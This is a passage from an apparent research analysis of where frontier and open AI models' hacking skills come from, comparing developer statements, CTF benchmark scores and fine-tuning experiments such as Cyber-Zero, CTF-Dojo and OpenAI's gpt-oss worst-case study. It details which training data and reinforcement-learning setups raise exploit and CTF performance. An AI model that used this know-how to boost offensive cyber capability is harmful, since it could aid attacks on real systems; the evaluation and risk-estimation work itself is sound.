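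Anthropic's account of patching is also unclear about whether the skill came from targeted training. The company had Sonnet 4.5 patch flaws from CyberGym, then asked Claude to compare the patches with ones people had written. Claude judged 15% of them equivalent. Anthropic took this as a sign that patching is an emergent ability, its term for a skill that smaller models lack and that training did not necessarily target. But patching was one of the skills the team had worked on, so a model may have had relevant practice even when Anthropic calls a skill emergent.

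### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% on the Professional CTF set almost three months earlier. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, direct training to identify vulnerabilities did not cause the rise from 27% to 76%.

The wording does not cover practice at exploiting flaws or solving CTF challenges, though, and "directly" does not rule out security problems among the general coding tasks. In December, OpenAI had also advertised better security performance in GPT-5.2-Codex without explaining what training had produced it.

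The new training did not raise the peak score on the Professional CTF set, where GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on pass@12. A higher score was possible, since GPT-5.4 reportedly scored 88% a month later. Perhaps OpenAI trained the wrong skill for this test. Finding a vulnerability in a large codebase is different from solving a CTF challenge, in which the competitor already knows that there is a flaw and has to exploit it.

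The training may instead have improved the model's reliability, which pass@12 largely hides. It may also have included too little vulnerability training to matter much; OpenAI does not give the amount. The flat result is some evidence that training a model to find flaws does little for its best CTF performance, but it is not evidence about the effect of training on CTF challenges.

### Claude Mythos Preview

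In April 2026 Anthropic again described hacking ability as a by-product. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic does not say how much coding and reasoning each contributed.

Other writers have turned the statement into a stronger claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which does not follow from the statement. A company can include security exercises in its coding data to improve a model's programming without aiming to improve its ability to attack systems. Six months earlier, Anthropic had a team improving Claude's ability to find and patch flaws. If it reused that team's material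 in training Mythos Preview, the model was trained on security tasks.

If the by-product account is right, Mythos Preview's security skills should have risen about as much as its other skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers the security half of this comparison. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, in a field that was already improving quickly.

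However, the line shows only past progress in security, so a model that was seven months ahead in everything would give the same result. Mythos Preview also improved a lot outside security. Digital Watch reports that it scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line work, which is 16.6 points above Claude Opus 4.6. A jump of that size is consistent with the by-product account and with a large role for practice at operating a computer, but one benchmark is not enough to establish how far ahead the model was in general.

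Epoch AI found clear evidence of improvement in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, but much weaker evidence of improvement in finding flaws. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but they had received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

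Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 to find flaws but avoided training it in advanced exploitation. If Anthropic kept to that policy, Mythos Preview's clearest gain came in exploitation, a skill it had not been trained for, which supports the by-product account. This argument is weak because Anthropic may have changed its policy. The best models also already score near the maximum on every good public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so an equally large gain in that skill could have gone unnoticed.

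Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy that Anthropic saved before it finished training the model. Epoch AI found that the checkpoint's security skills were very close to those of GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger, so much of the model's lead seems to have come late in training, probably from reinforcement learning and not from pretraining. A list of the training tasks that Anthropic used between the two versions would explain the gain better than the general statement does.

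### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI has a general version of GPT-5.5 and a version for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. On CyberGym, the general model reportedly scored 81.8% and the Cyber version 85.6%. The two models appear to differ only in security-specific training, and the gap between their scores is just 3.8 points, or about 57 of the test's 1,507 flaws.

But the general model may have lost points by refusing to do some of the tasks. Suppose the two versions were equally skilled, and GPT-5.5-Cyber attempted every task while GPT-5.5 refused some. The share of refusals that would produce the whole gap is

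$$1 - \frac{81.8}{85.6} \approx 4.4\%$$

The gap is about 67 tasks. Part or all of it could come from greater willingness, because a company that makes a model for security professionals has good reason to reduce its refusals. Safeguards can also change which model handles a request. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its systems might send requests with a high security risk to GPT-5.2 instead.

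The test may also fail to show a difference in skill. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which puts the practical maximum near 95%. It suspects that the best models have already reached the limit of what the test can measure. CyberGym is also not a CTF test, because the model starts with a description of the flaw and only has to cause a crash. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether security training raises CTF scores a good deal or not at all.

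### Removing the security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's experiment is much more informative because the company changed the training data and measured the result. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. It traced the improvement to security-related content in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training, and to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

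Before the release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It planned to let anyone download the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want such a release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

To measure the effect, Moonshot used an internal exploit development benchmark built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The agent receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code the agent chooses while the usual protections are on. This resembles the binary exploitation category of a CTF contest, except that the flaws come from real software instead of being planted for the contest.

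Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the score of the previous model, Kimi K3:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

With the security data, the score rose by 57.2 points over K3. Without it, the score still rose by 47.7 points. The share of the gain that survived is

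$$\frac{81.0 - 33.3}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{47.7}{57.2} \approx 83\%$$

or about five-sixths. Most of the improvement did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

The removed security data looks more important if we count failures. The model failed on 19.0% of the tasks without it, twice the 9.5% with it. Points near the top of a scale are usually harder to gain than points in the middle, and a common way to allow for this is to compare the log-odds of success. By that measure, about 73% of the gain remained without the security data, so the data accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain instead of a sixth.

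Moonshot's filter may also have been incomplete. General coding tasks include fixing bugs, and some bugs are security holes, so the released model probably still had some relevant practice. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, as Kimi explains in the launch post, so the removal could not undo what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The experiment therefore probably understates what all security material contributes, because it measures only the part that Moonshot could identify and leave out of the later stages.

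### What produced the rest of Kimi's gain

The surviving five-sixths could have come from practice with software and tools, from better reasoning or from both. Other tests of the two models offer some guidance. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, collects scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ran K3 and the released version of K3.1 Pro on the same benchmarks:

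| Test | Subject | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Security | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 23% | 25% |

Scores rose by 15 to 54 points on the tests in which an agent takes a sequence of actions, and by only 2 to 5 points on the others. Franzen concludes that the model improved more at carrying out tasks than at reasoning. If so, the large gain in security probably came mainly from practice at tasks with many steps.

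This is among the best evidence for the agentic explanation, since K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model and Moonshot had removed the most obvious other possible cause. The pattern also resembles the step from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, where skill at operating a computer seemed to matter more than skill at writing code. K3.1 Pro barely improved on SciCode, which is also a programming test.

However, Moonshot trained the model in hundreds of domains at once, and practice in business software or research could have taught it many of the same habits as practice in coding. The Terminal-Bench jump may also overstate the improvement. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, Kimi reports a smaller rise, from 55.95% to 61.2%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 limits the resources an agent can use, so K3 may have scored badly partly because it handled those limits poorly.

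Reasoning may still have mattered even though it improved only a little, because a model weaker at reasoning than K3 might have gained much less from the same practice.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic also tried to lower Claude Opus 4.7's security skills without lowering its other skills. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Anthropic released the model about a week after announcing Mythos Preview.

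The blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 was similar to Opus 4.6 in security, although it was more capable overall. If hacking skill always rose with general ability, Opus 4.7 should have been better at security. Anthropic's efforts may therefore have worked, at least well enough to cancel out the gain expected from general progress.

This can be reconciled with the Kimi result, where security skills rose steeply despite the removal. K3.1 Pro had improved far more over K3 in other agentic work, so there was a much larger gain to cancel out. The companies may also have used different methods. Moonshot left material out, but Anthropic has not described what it did. If Anthropic trained its model to do worse at hacking, that could lower the score by more than security data had ever raised it.

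Anthropic has not published a score for Opus 4.7 without these efforts, which leaves other explanations open. General progress between the two models may have been too small to affect security skills, or may have come in areas that matter little for hacking, such as image recognition. Anthropic also released the model with safeguards that block dangerous requests. If an outside test leaves them on, blocked requests would look like a lack of skill.

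### How far to trust the developers

These companies know what their training contained, so their statements deserve more weight than an outsider's guess, but they also have reasons to prefer one description to another. Calling hacking skill a by-product lets a company avoid the charge that it built a hacking tool, and advertising security training appeals to customers who defend networks. Moonshot wanted to show that the removal had made an open model safer, so it had a reason to exaggerate the effect. It reported a modest effect, which makes the result more believable.

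Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained Moonshot's Kimi model to hack, but its reinforcement learning included security tasks, and those tasks and related text together added 9.5 points to its score. The phrase "not explicitly trained" can leave out training of this kind, and Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview would be equally true of a model that had received it.

We can use the Kimi result for a rough guess about OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%. If security data produced the same share of that gain, it contributed

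$$49 \times \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

This assumes that OpenAI's training included a similar amount of security material and that the material helped as much on a different test. The true figure could be close to zero, because OpenAI says it had not yet trained its models directly to identify vulnerabilities. It could also be much higher than 8 points if the training included CTF challenges, which would have been practice for the kind of test OpenAI used.

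## Training experiments on open models

Anyone can download an open model, train it further and test what changed. Several teams have done this with CTF challenges since 2025. Because they chose the training material, interpreting their experiments takes less guesswork than comparing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. However, most of the models they trained are small and solve few challenges above high-school level.

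### A software-engineering model on CTF challenges

*Cyber-Zero*, published in August 2025, tests fairly directly whether training on software tasks carries over to hacking. Zhuo and colleagues used 323 challenges: 91 from the high-school-level InterCode-CTF, 192 from the university-level NYU CTF Bench, and 40 from Cybench. Every model had one attempt at each challenge, with at most 40 turns. All models used the same harness and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

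One of the models, SWE-agent-LM, is a coding model that other researchers had tuned on records of agents doing software-engineering work. Zhuo and colleagues compared it with a general model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct, and with the newer Qwen3. They then trained all three on 9,464 simulated CTF runs and tested them again. The versions in this table have 32 billion parameters ("32B"):

| Model | CTF training | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench | All 323 |
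|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM | Before | 34.1% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Before | 68.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 | Before | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM | After | 71.4% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | After | 71.4% | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 | After | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

Before the CTF training, the software-engineering model did worse than the general one on all three collections, and its 7B version solved no challenges. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill at debugging and completing code does not transfer to security, which they say requires deeper exploration, an ability to spot vulnerabilities and familiarity with specialised tools.

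### Does the result show that coding skills don't transfer?

The percentages correspond to 41 solved challenges for SWE-agent-LM-32B and 75 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. InterCode-CTF accounts for 31 of the 34-challenge difference. On the two harder collections, which are closer to OpenAI's professional set, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 10 challenges and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that the coding model failed at many easy challenges, but it provides very little evidence about hard ones.

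When Zhuo and colleagues read the runs of the 7B model that scored zero, they found that it had trouble following basic instructions, and they suspect it had overfitted to software tasks. A model with that problem would fail in an unfamiliar harness whatever it knew about security. After the CTF training, this 7B model solved 16.7% of the challenges, almost the same as the general 7B model's 16.8%. It seems unlikely to have lost its underlying abilities and then relearned them all from a few thousand examples.

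The scores after training also count against the coding explanation. If software practice had given SWE-agent-LM useful habits that were masked by the harness, it should have outscored the general model once it had learned to work in that harness. Instead, at 32B, it solved 85 challenges and the general model solved 90. Perhaps the CTF training was extensive enough to erase earlier differences.

The relationship between the two models is also unclear. Zhuo and colleagues say that SWE-agent-LM came from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code, and that they compared it with the ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct. If so, the models differ in more than agentic training. But the same team's next paper lists identical scores for the comparison model under the name Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. If that label is right, the main difference between the models is tuning on software-engineering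 runs, which makes the comparison cleaner. The "general" model, which did about as well as Qwen3, would then also be a coding model.

SWE-agent-LM is a poor stand-in for OpenAI's Codex models because it learned by imitation, while their training included reinforcement learning. A model that copies bug-fixing runs probably copies their routine as well, such as reproducing the bug, editing a file and running the tests. Reinforcement learning rewards the result and lets the model find its own method, so it may teach habits that transfer more easily to new kinds of task.

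A later comparison suggests that the effect of coding practice depends heavily on the details of the training. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026) reports that a Qwen3.5 model scored 19.68% on NYU CTF Bench, while two versions with further coding-oriented training scored 4.79% and 23.40%. The SWE-agent-LM result alone is therefore not enough to conclude that coding skills generally fail to transfer to CTF challenges.

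### Did Qwen3's reasoning training help?

Alibaba gave the Qwen3 models reasoning training, but before the CTF training, Qwen3-32B solved four fewer challenges than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This looks like evidence that reasoning training did not improve CTF scores.

Qwen3's poor performance may only reflect the test settings. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, and Zhuo and colleagues do not say whether they switched it on. If it was off, their test measures only how well Qwen3 acts without extended thinking. Greedy decoding could also have hurt the model by making it repeat itself. Before the CTF training, Qwen3-32B issued the same command three times in a row in 22.0% of its completed Cybench runs, and the 8B version did so in 51.6%. But Qwen3-14B did no better on NYU CTF Bench when Zhuo and colleagues sampled its output more randomly, so greedy decoding was probably not the main problem.

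After the CTF training, Qwen3-32B solved 108 challenges, compared with 90 for Qwen2.5. One explanation is that a model that reasons better learns more from the same practice, which would make sense if solving a challenge takes both a good idea and reliable execution. At 14B, however, Qwen3 started 5.2 points ahead and gained slightly less than Qwen2.5. The two generations also differ in pretraining, so these scores can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

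### What the simulated runs taught

Zhuo and colleagues generated their training data without running commands on real computers. They collected 6,188 solutions that human competitors had published, then had one copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 play a competitor and another simulate the Linux terminal. Only the terminal's copy was given the solution. It generated plausible output for each command and added a small hint when the competitor got stuck. The team kept a simulated session only if it ended with the right flag and passed several checks on format and realism.

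They also tried a cheaper method, in which the model wrote each run in one go. These runs were more direct and contained fewer errors. The effect on Qwen3-14B was dramatic:

| Qwen3-14B | InterCode-CTF | Cybench | Cybench runs stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CTF training | 60.4% | 12.5% | 27.8% |
| Runs written in one go | 34.1% | 7.5% | 63.6% |
| Runs from the two-model simulation | 73.6% | 20.0% | 10.9% |

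The model performed much worse after training on the direct runs than with no CTF training. Both the direct and simulated runs were meant to show how to solve CTF challenges, so security content alone does not explain the gain from the simulated runs. The simulated runs included failed commands followed by a change of plan, which the direct runs largely lacked. A model trained only on solutions without failed commands has no example of what to do when a command fails, and may repeat it.

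This evidence supports the agentic explanation more strongly than the comparison with SWE-agent-LM counts against it. Practice at trying, failing and recovering helped the model, and a model could in principle also get that practice from software projects. But in this experiment the practice came from security challenges, and a small model may need to train on examples of recovery in the same setting where it will have to recover.

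### CTF-Dojo: fewer runs on real challenges

Simulated output can be wrong, and nobody can check it without the real program. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore moved to real challenge environments in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They took 658 challenges from a public archive run by pwn.college, a site that teaches security, and used a language model to write the configuration for running each one in its own container, an isolated software environment. They repeated the set-up in three independent rounds, and 650 challenges passed the automatic checks every time.

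Two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges repeatedly, with up to 40 turns per run. The team kept the runs that captured the flag, at most two per challenge. This left 486 runs covering 274 challenges, which they used to train Qwen3 by imitation:

| Share of the 323 test challenges solved | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CTF training | 13.3% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
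| 486 runs on real challenges (CTF-Dojo) | 18.9% | 25.7% | 31.9% |
| 9,464 simulated runs (Cyber-Zero) | 23.2% | 29.1% | 33.4% |

At 32B, training on the real runs produced 87% of the gain from training on the simulated ones, with about a twentieth as many examples. The 486 real runs probably contained little security knowledge that was not already in the model's pretraining data, so they more likely taught it how to use what it knew. This explanation fits less well with the model's score, which was still rising almost in a straight line when the data ran out. If the model were only picking up a few general habits, its score should have levelled off early.

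*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that the filter accepts any run that captures the flag, without checking how the agent got it. A run in which the agent guessed correctly or happened upon a carelessly placed flag would pass, and the student would learn from it.

CTF-Dojo also includes a small test of whether models fail for lack of insight. For 150 of the 658 challenges, the team had a human competitor's published solution, which they could give to the model as a hint after removing the flag. With these hints, the average number of challenges solved across six models rose from 168 to 217. If all 49 extra solutions came from the challenges with hints, the hints turned failure into success on about a third of them. The models had therefore often failed because they lacked an idea, which they could carry out once they had it. The test doesn't fully separate insight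 from execution, since published solutions often contain working commands as well as ideas.

### Open models with different training

The CTF-Dojo paper also reports scores for several larger open models without added CTF training. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, solved 30.3% of the 323 challenges. Kimi K2, which Moonshot had trained extensively on tool use, solved 25.1%. Qwen3-Coder, the Qwen3 family's coding model, solved 24.5%, just eight more challenges than the general Qwen3-32B.

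DeepSeek-V3, the general model, did best in this group, although one would expect Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder to lead if agentic coding training strongly raised CTF scores. Its relative lead was largest on Cybench, where it solved 27.5% of the challenges, compared with 15.0% for Kimi K2 and 10.0% for Qwen3-Coder. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 with its own coding version, because these models come from different developers and differ in size and pretraining. The Cybench set also has only 40 challenges, so DeepSeek-V3 solved just five more than Kimi K2.

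Zhuo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B separately on runs from the coding model, Qwen3-Coder, and the general model, DeepSeek-V3. It reached 29.4% with only the Qwen3-Coder runs and 31.3% with only the DeepSeek-V3 runs, so learning from a coding specialist brought no advantage.

### Reinforcement learning with small models

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, which is a serious obstacle for small models. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average, so a group in which every attempt gets the same score teaches it nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains no success is

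$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-p)^8$$

If a model has probability p of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 6% when p is 30%. It rises to 92% when p is 1%, so nearly all of a weak model's practice on hard challenges is wasted.

For *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) wrote a program that generates 50 types of cryptography challenges. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, to solve them with up to four calls to a Python tool. The model received the main reward for the right flag and smaller rewards for a valid tool call, code that ran and an answer in the right format. On hard challenges, it almost never earned the main reward and learned to collect the smaller ones instead, so the team trained it only on easy challenges.

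After about 250 training steps, the model solved 88–90% of the easy test challenges at least once in eight attempts. The untrained model's score is uncertain because the paper gives 35% in its introduction, while its results imply 10%. The gain is large either way, but even the most consistent version of the trained model solved only 24% of the challenges in a majority of its attempts.

The model learned basic tool use faster than it learned to solve the problems. The share of its code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 training steps, and its use of the right answer format improved within 50 steps. The share of attempts that found the flag rose from 10% to 30%, but gradually throughout training. One would expect this if finding the right approach is a separate and harder skill.

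Muzsai and colleagues then tested the model on 120 picoCTF challenges from several categories. Two of the three trained versions solved 18% of them at least once in eight attempts, a gain of 8 to 11 points. The third, which had trained without hints, gained about one point. These gains were small for a model that had become very good at one family of puzzles, but the test was harsh because 95 of the challenges came with files that the agent could not handle properly.

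The same paper also compares OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. On the generated challenges, o3 solved 32% without tools and GPT-4.1 solved 26%. With Python, o3 solved 92% and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. So o3 had a large advantage only when it could run code. However, Muzsai and colleagues limited the models to 4,096 tokens without tools and 8,192 with them, and the lower limit cut off some of o3's reasoning.

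In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) trained a different skill, the use of the operating system itself. They distinguish this from programming in a terminal, where the model uses the shell only to write and run code. In one task, the flag is in an extended attribute, a label that is attached to a file but doesn't show up in an ordinary directory listing or a search of the file's contents. The agent has to know that such labels exist and which command reads them.

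Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 155 hiding techniques. They hid eight flags in each container to avoid groups in which every attempt failed. The model earned 15 points for each flag it found and lost one point for each turn it took. On a separate test of 15 skills, its success rate rose from 11.6% to 43.6%.

On InterCode-CTF, the trained model solved 32 of 100 challenges. It improved by 33 percentage points in forensics, but Bradway and colleagues describe the overall result as a change in which challenges it solved. It may not have improved overall, since the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 38 of 91 challenges from this collection in the Cyber-Zero experiment, although in a different harness.

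One reason for the weak transfer may be that CTF collections seldom test this skill. Bradway and colleagues had a language model classify the tasks in several benchmarks, including Cybench and NYU CTF Bench. Tasks that required special knowledge of the operating system rarely made up more than 30% of a benchmark. Most of the others required programming or simple combinations of common commands. This somewhat supports the idea that coding skill matters in CTF challenges, since many consist largely of writing a program once the competitor knows what it should do.

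### OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much more powerful version of this kind of experiment before it released gpt-oss-120b, its open reasoning model, in August 2025. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if somebody retrained it for hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model on 264 CTF challenges, using the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and gave it a terminal with security tools and a web browser. They kept OpenAI's professional challenges for the final test.

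After training, the model scored slightly higher on professional challenges, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. Without hints, the model still failed every scenario on the cyber range. Training it to imitate successful runs of a forerunner of o3 did not help either, and no other method the team tried added more than four points. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 76% with 12 attempts per challenge, apparently on a harder set.

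The experiment by Wallace and colleagues is direct evidence on whether OpenAI could have produced the rise from 27% to 76% by adding CTF challenges to its training. Training on a few hundred challenges with OpenAI's own methods barely improved a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A far larger collection might do more, and Wallace and colleagues describe their data as small and incomplete. They also had an interest in finding a weak effect, because it supported the decision to release the model. But they were trying to build the strongest attack they could, and they reported that they failed to build a strong one.

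Wallace and colleagues report that most of the model's failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long a command could run, made mistakes using tools, ignored hints, or gave up on promising approaches and guessed the flag. They class these as failures of general agentic skill, in which OpenAI's later coding models were trained at length. Some could equally be failures of reasoning, since a model may abandon a promising approach because it did not recognise it as promising.

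The result seems to contradict CTF-Dojo, where training on 486 recorded runs raised Qwen3-32B's score by ten points. The models' different starting points could explain this. Qwen3-32B often got stuck in loops, and CTF runs could teach it basic agentic skills. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agentic tasks, so it would have had less to gain. If so, much of what small models learn from CTF practice is general agentic skill that isn't specific to security.

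### From small models to large ones

Training on CTF challenges clearly improves CTF performance in models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Cyber-Zero* tested one case of training a model to imitate software-engineering runs and found no improvement. None of the experiments above trained a model on mathematics alone and then tested it on CTF challenges, so they offer even less direct evidence about general reasoning training.

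Narrow training damages small models more easily than large ones. SWE-agent-LM-7B could no longer follow instructions properly, while the 32B version still could. A frontier model, with far more capacity and a broader mix of training, might lose nothing. Large models also succeed more often during reinforcement learning, so they could learn transferable habits from difficult software tasks on which an 8B model would earn no reward.

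Small models also need to learn skills that large ones already have, so the Qwen3 experiments may overstate how much strong models depend on security-specific training. CTF practice produced almost no gain in gpt-oss, and the much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement when Moonshot removed security data from its training.

Newer open models will not make the question easier to settle, because developers are mixing security tasks into general training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which an agent is given a software project and a known bug and must construct an input that triggers exactly that bug. OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases, compared with the 264 challenges in OpenAI's experiment. The developers regard this skill as a foundation for CTF challenges. It is also ordinary debugging, so any gain it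 produced could be attributed to either coding training or security training.

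## Results by challenge category

Scores rose in nearly every category, and many of the differences between categories amount to one or two challenges, which makes it hard to tell whether general reasoning training or practice with tools produced most of the gain. General reasoning training should raise scores most in cryptography and in reverse-engineering challenges where the main difficulty is understanding a program, whereas practice with tools should raise them most in web and binary exploitation. Those two categories require the competitor to probe a running system, read its responses and adjust the attack.

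### Why categories are a blunt test

A challenge's category describes its subject but is only a weak guide to the work it requires. GPT-5 solved a power-supply challenge that Reworr and colleagues list under systems and reverse engineering, but the solution depended on control theory. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* describes a cryptography challenge from a set of expert-level tests that also require the model to build attacks under tight resource limits and chain several specialised skills. Either agentic coding training or general reasoning training could raise scores on challenges like these.

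Some categories also depend more on the harness. A cryptography challenge may consist of a few files, while web and binary exploitation challenges usually run on a server. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that many of the 62 challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, an early-2025 contest, required contact with external machines, which was a significant hurdle for the AI agents. A harness that made such contact easier would raise web and binary exploitation scores without any change in the model, and the gain would look like a benefit of practice with tools.

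Difficulty varies between categories too. In the set that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4, 11 of the 15 web challenges were easy, compared with 7 of the 22 cryptography challenges. Opus 4 solved 80% of the web challenges and 36% of the cryptography ones, a gap of 44 points. It solved 4 of 7 easy cryptography challenges, 2 of 6 medium ones and 2 of 9 hard ones. At those rates, a cryptography set with the same mix of difficulty as the web set would have given it a score of

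$$\frac{11 \times \frac{4}{7} + 2 \times \frac{2}{6} + 2 \times \frac{2}{9}}{15} \approx 49\%$$

The gap would then be 31 points, so difficulty accounts for about 30% of it.

### How the mix of categories affects totals

Public collections contain very different numbers of challenges in each category. Zhuo and colleagues count them as follows:

| Category | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
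|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | 51 | 16 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 51 | 6 |
| Binary exploitation | 2 | 38 | 2 |
| Web exploitation | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Forensics | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 31 | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 91 | 192 | 40 |

Suppose a model's success rate in binary exploitation rises by 50 percentage points and nothing else changes. The effect on the total depends on the category's share of the collection:

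$$\text{NYU CTF Bench: } 50 \times \frac{38}{192} \approx 9.9 \text{ points} \qquad \text{Cybench: } 50 \times \frac{2}{40} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

A 50-point rise in binary exploitation would amount to only one extra challenge on Cybench. The same rise in cryptography would add 13.3 points to the overall score on NYU CTF Bench and 20 on Cybench. A model could therefore get much better at binary exploitation and appear to make almost no progress on Cybench.

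The two benchmarks look more alike when their categories are grouped by the explanation that gains in them would support. Cryptography and reverse engineering make up 53% of NYU CTF Bench and 55% of Cybench, while web and binary exploitation make up 27% and 25%. On either benchmark, an improvement in the first pair of categories raises the total about twice as much as an equal improvement in the second pair. If reasoning helps mainly with cryptography and reverse engineering, a large rise in the total is therefore easier to achieve through better reasoning.

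### Claude's results

Anthropic published counts by category for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released together in May 2025. A model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 30 attempts:

| Category | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | 12 of 15 (80%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 1 challenge |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 (36%) | 7 of 22 (32%) | 1 challenge |
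| Binary exploitation | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 2 challenges |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 challenge |
| Network attacks | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 challenge |

Opus 4 led by 22 points in binary exploitation, 25 points in network attacks and 5 points in cryptography. The larger leads in the first two categories are weak evidence that it was mainly better at using tools, because they come from only two challenges in binary exploitation and one in network attacks. A challenge counted as solved if one of 30 attempts succeeded, so a single lucky run could have produced the entire lead in network attacks.

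Opus 4 solved three hard challenges, all among the 10 in cryptography and reverse engineering. It solved none of the 4 in web and binary exploitation. This difference could be chance, because a model with a 30% success rate would fail all four about 24% of the time.

Even the number of challenges is uncertain. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same totals of 31 and 25 solved, but out of 48 challenges, whereas the categories above add up to 58. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 may explain the difference. Its text describes the same sets, but its charts include only 13 web, 18 cryptography, 7 binary exploitation and 6 reverse-engineering challenges, which add up to 48 with the four network challenges. Cryptography is Opus 4's weakest category on either count, but if Anthropic also scored the model on the smaller sets, it solved 92% of the web challenges and 44% of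 the cryptography ones.

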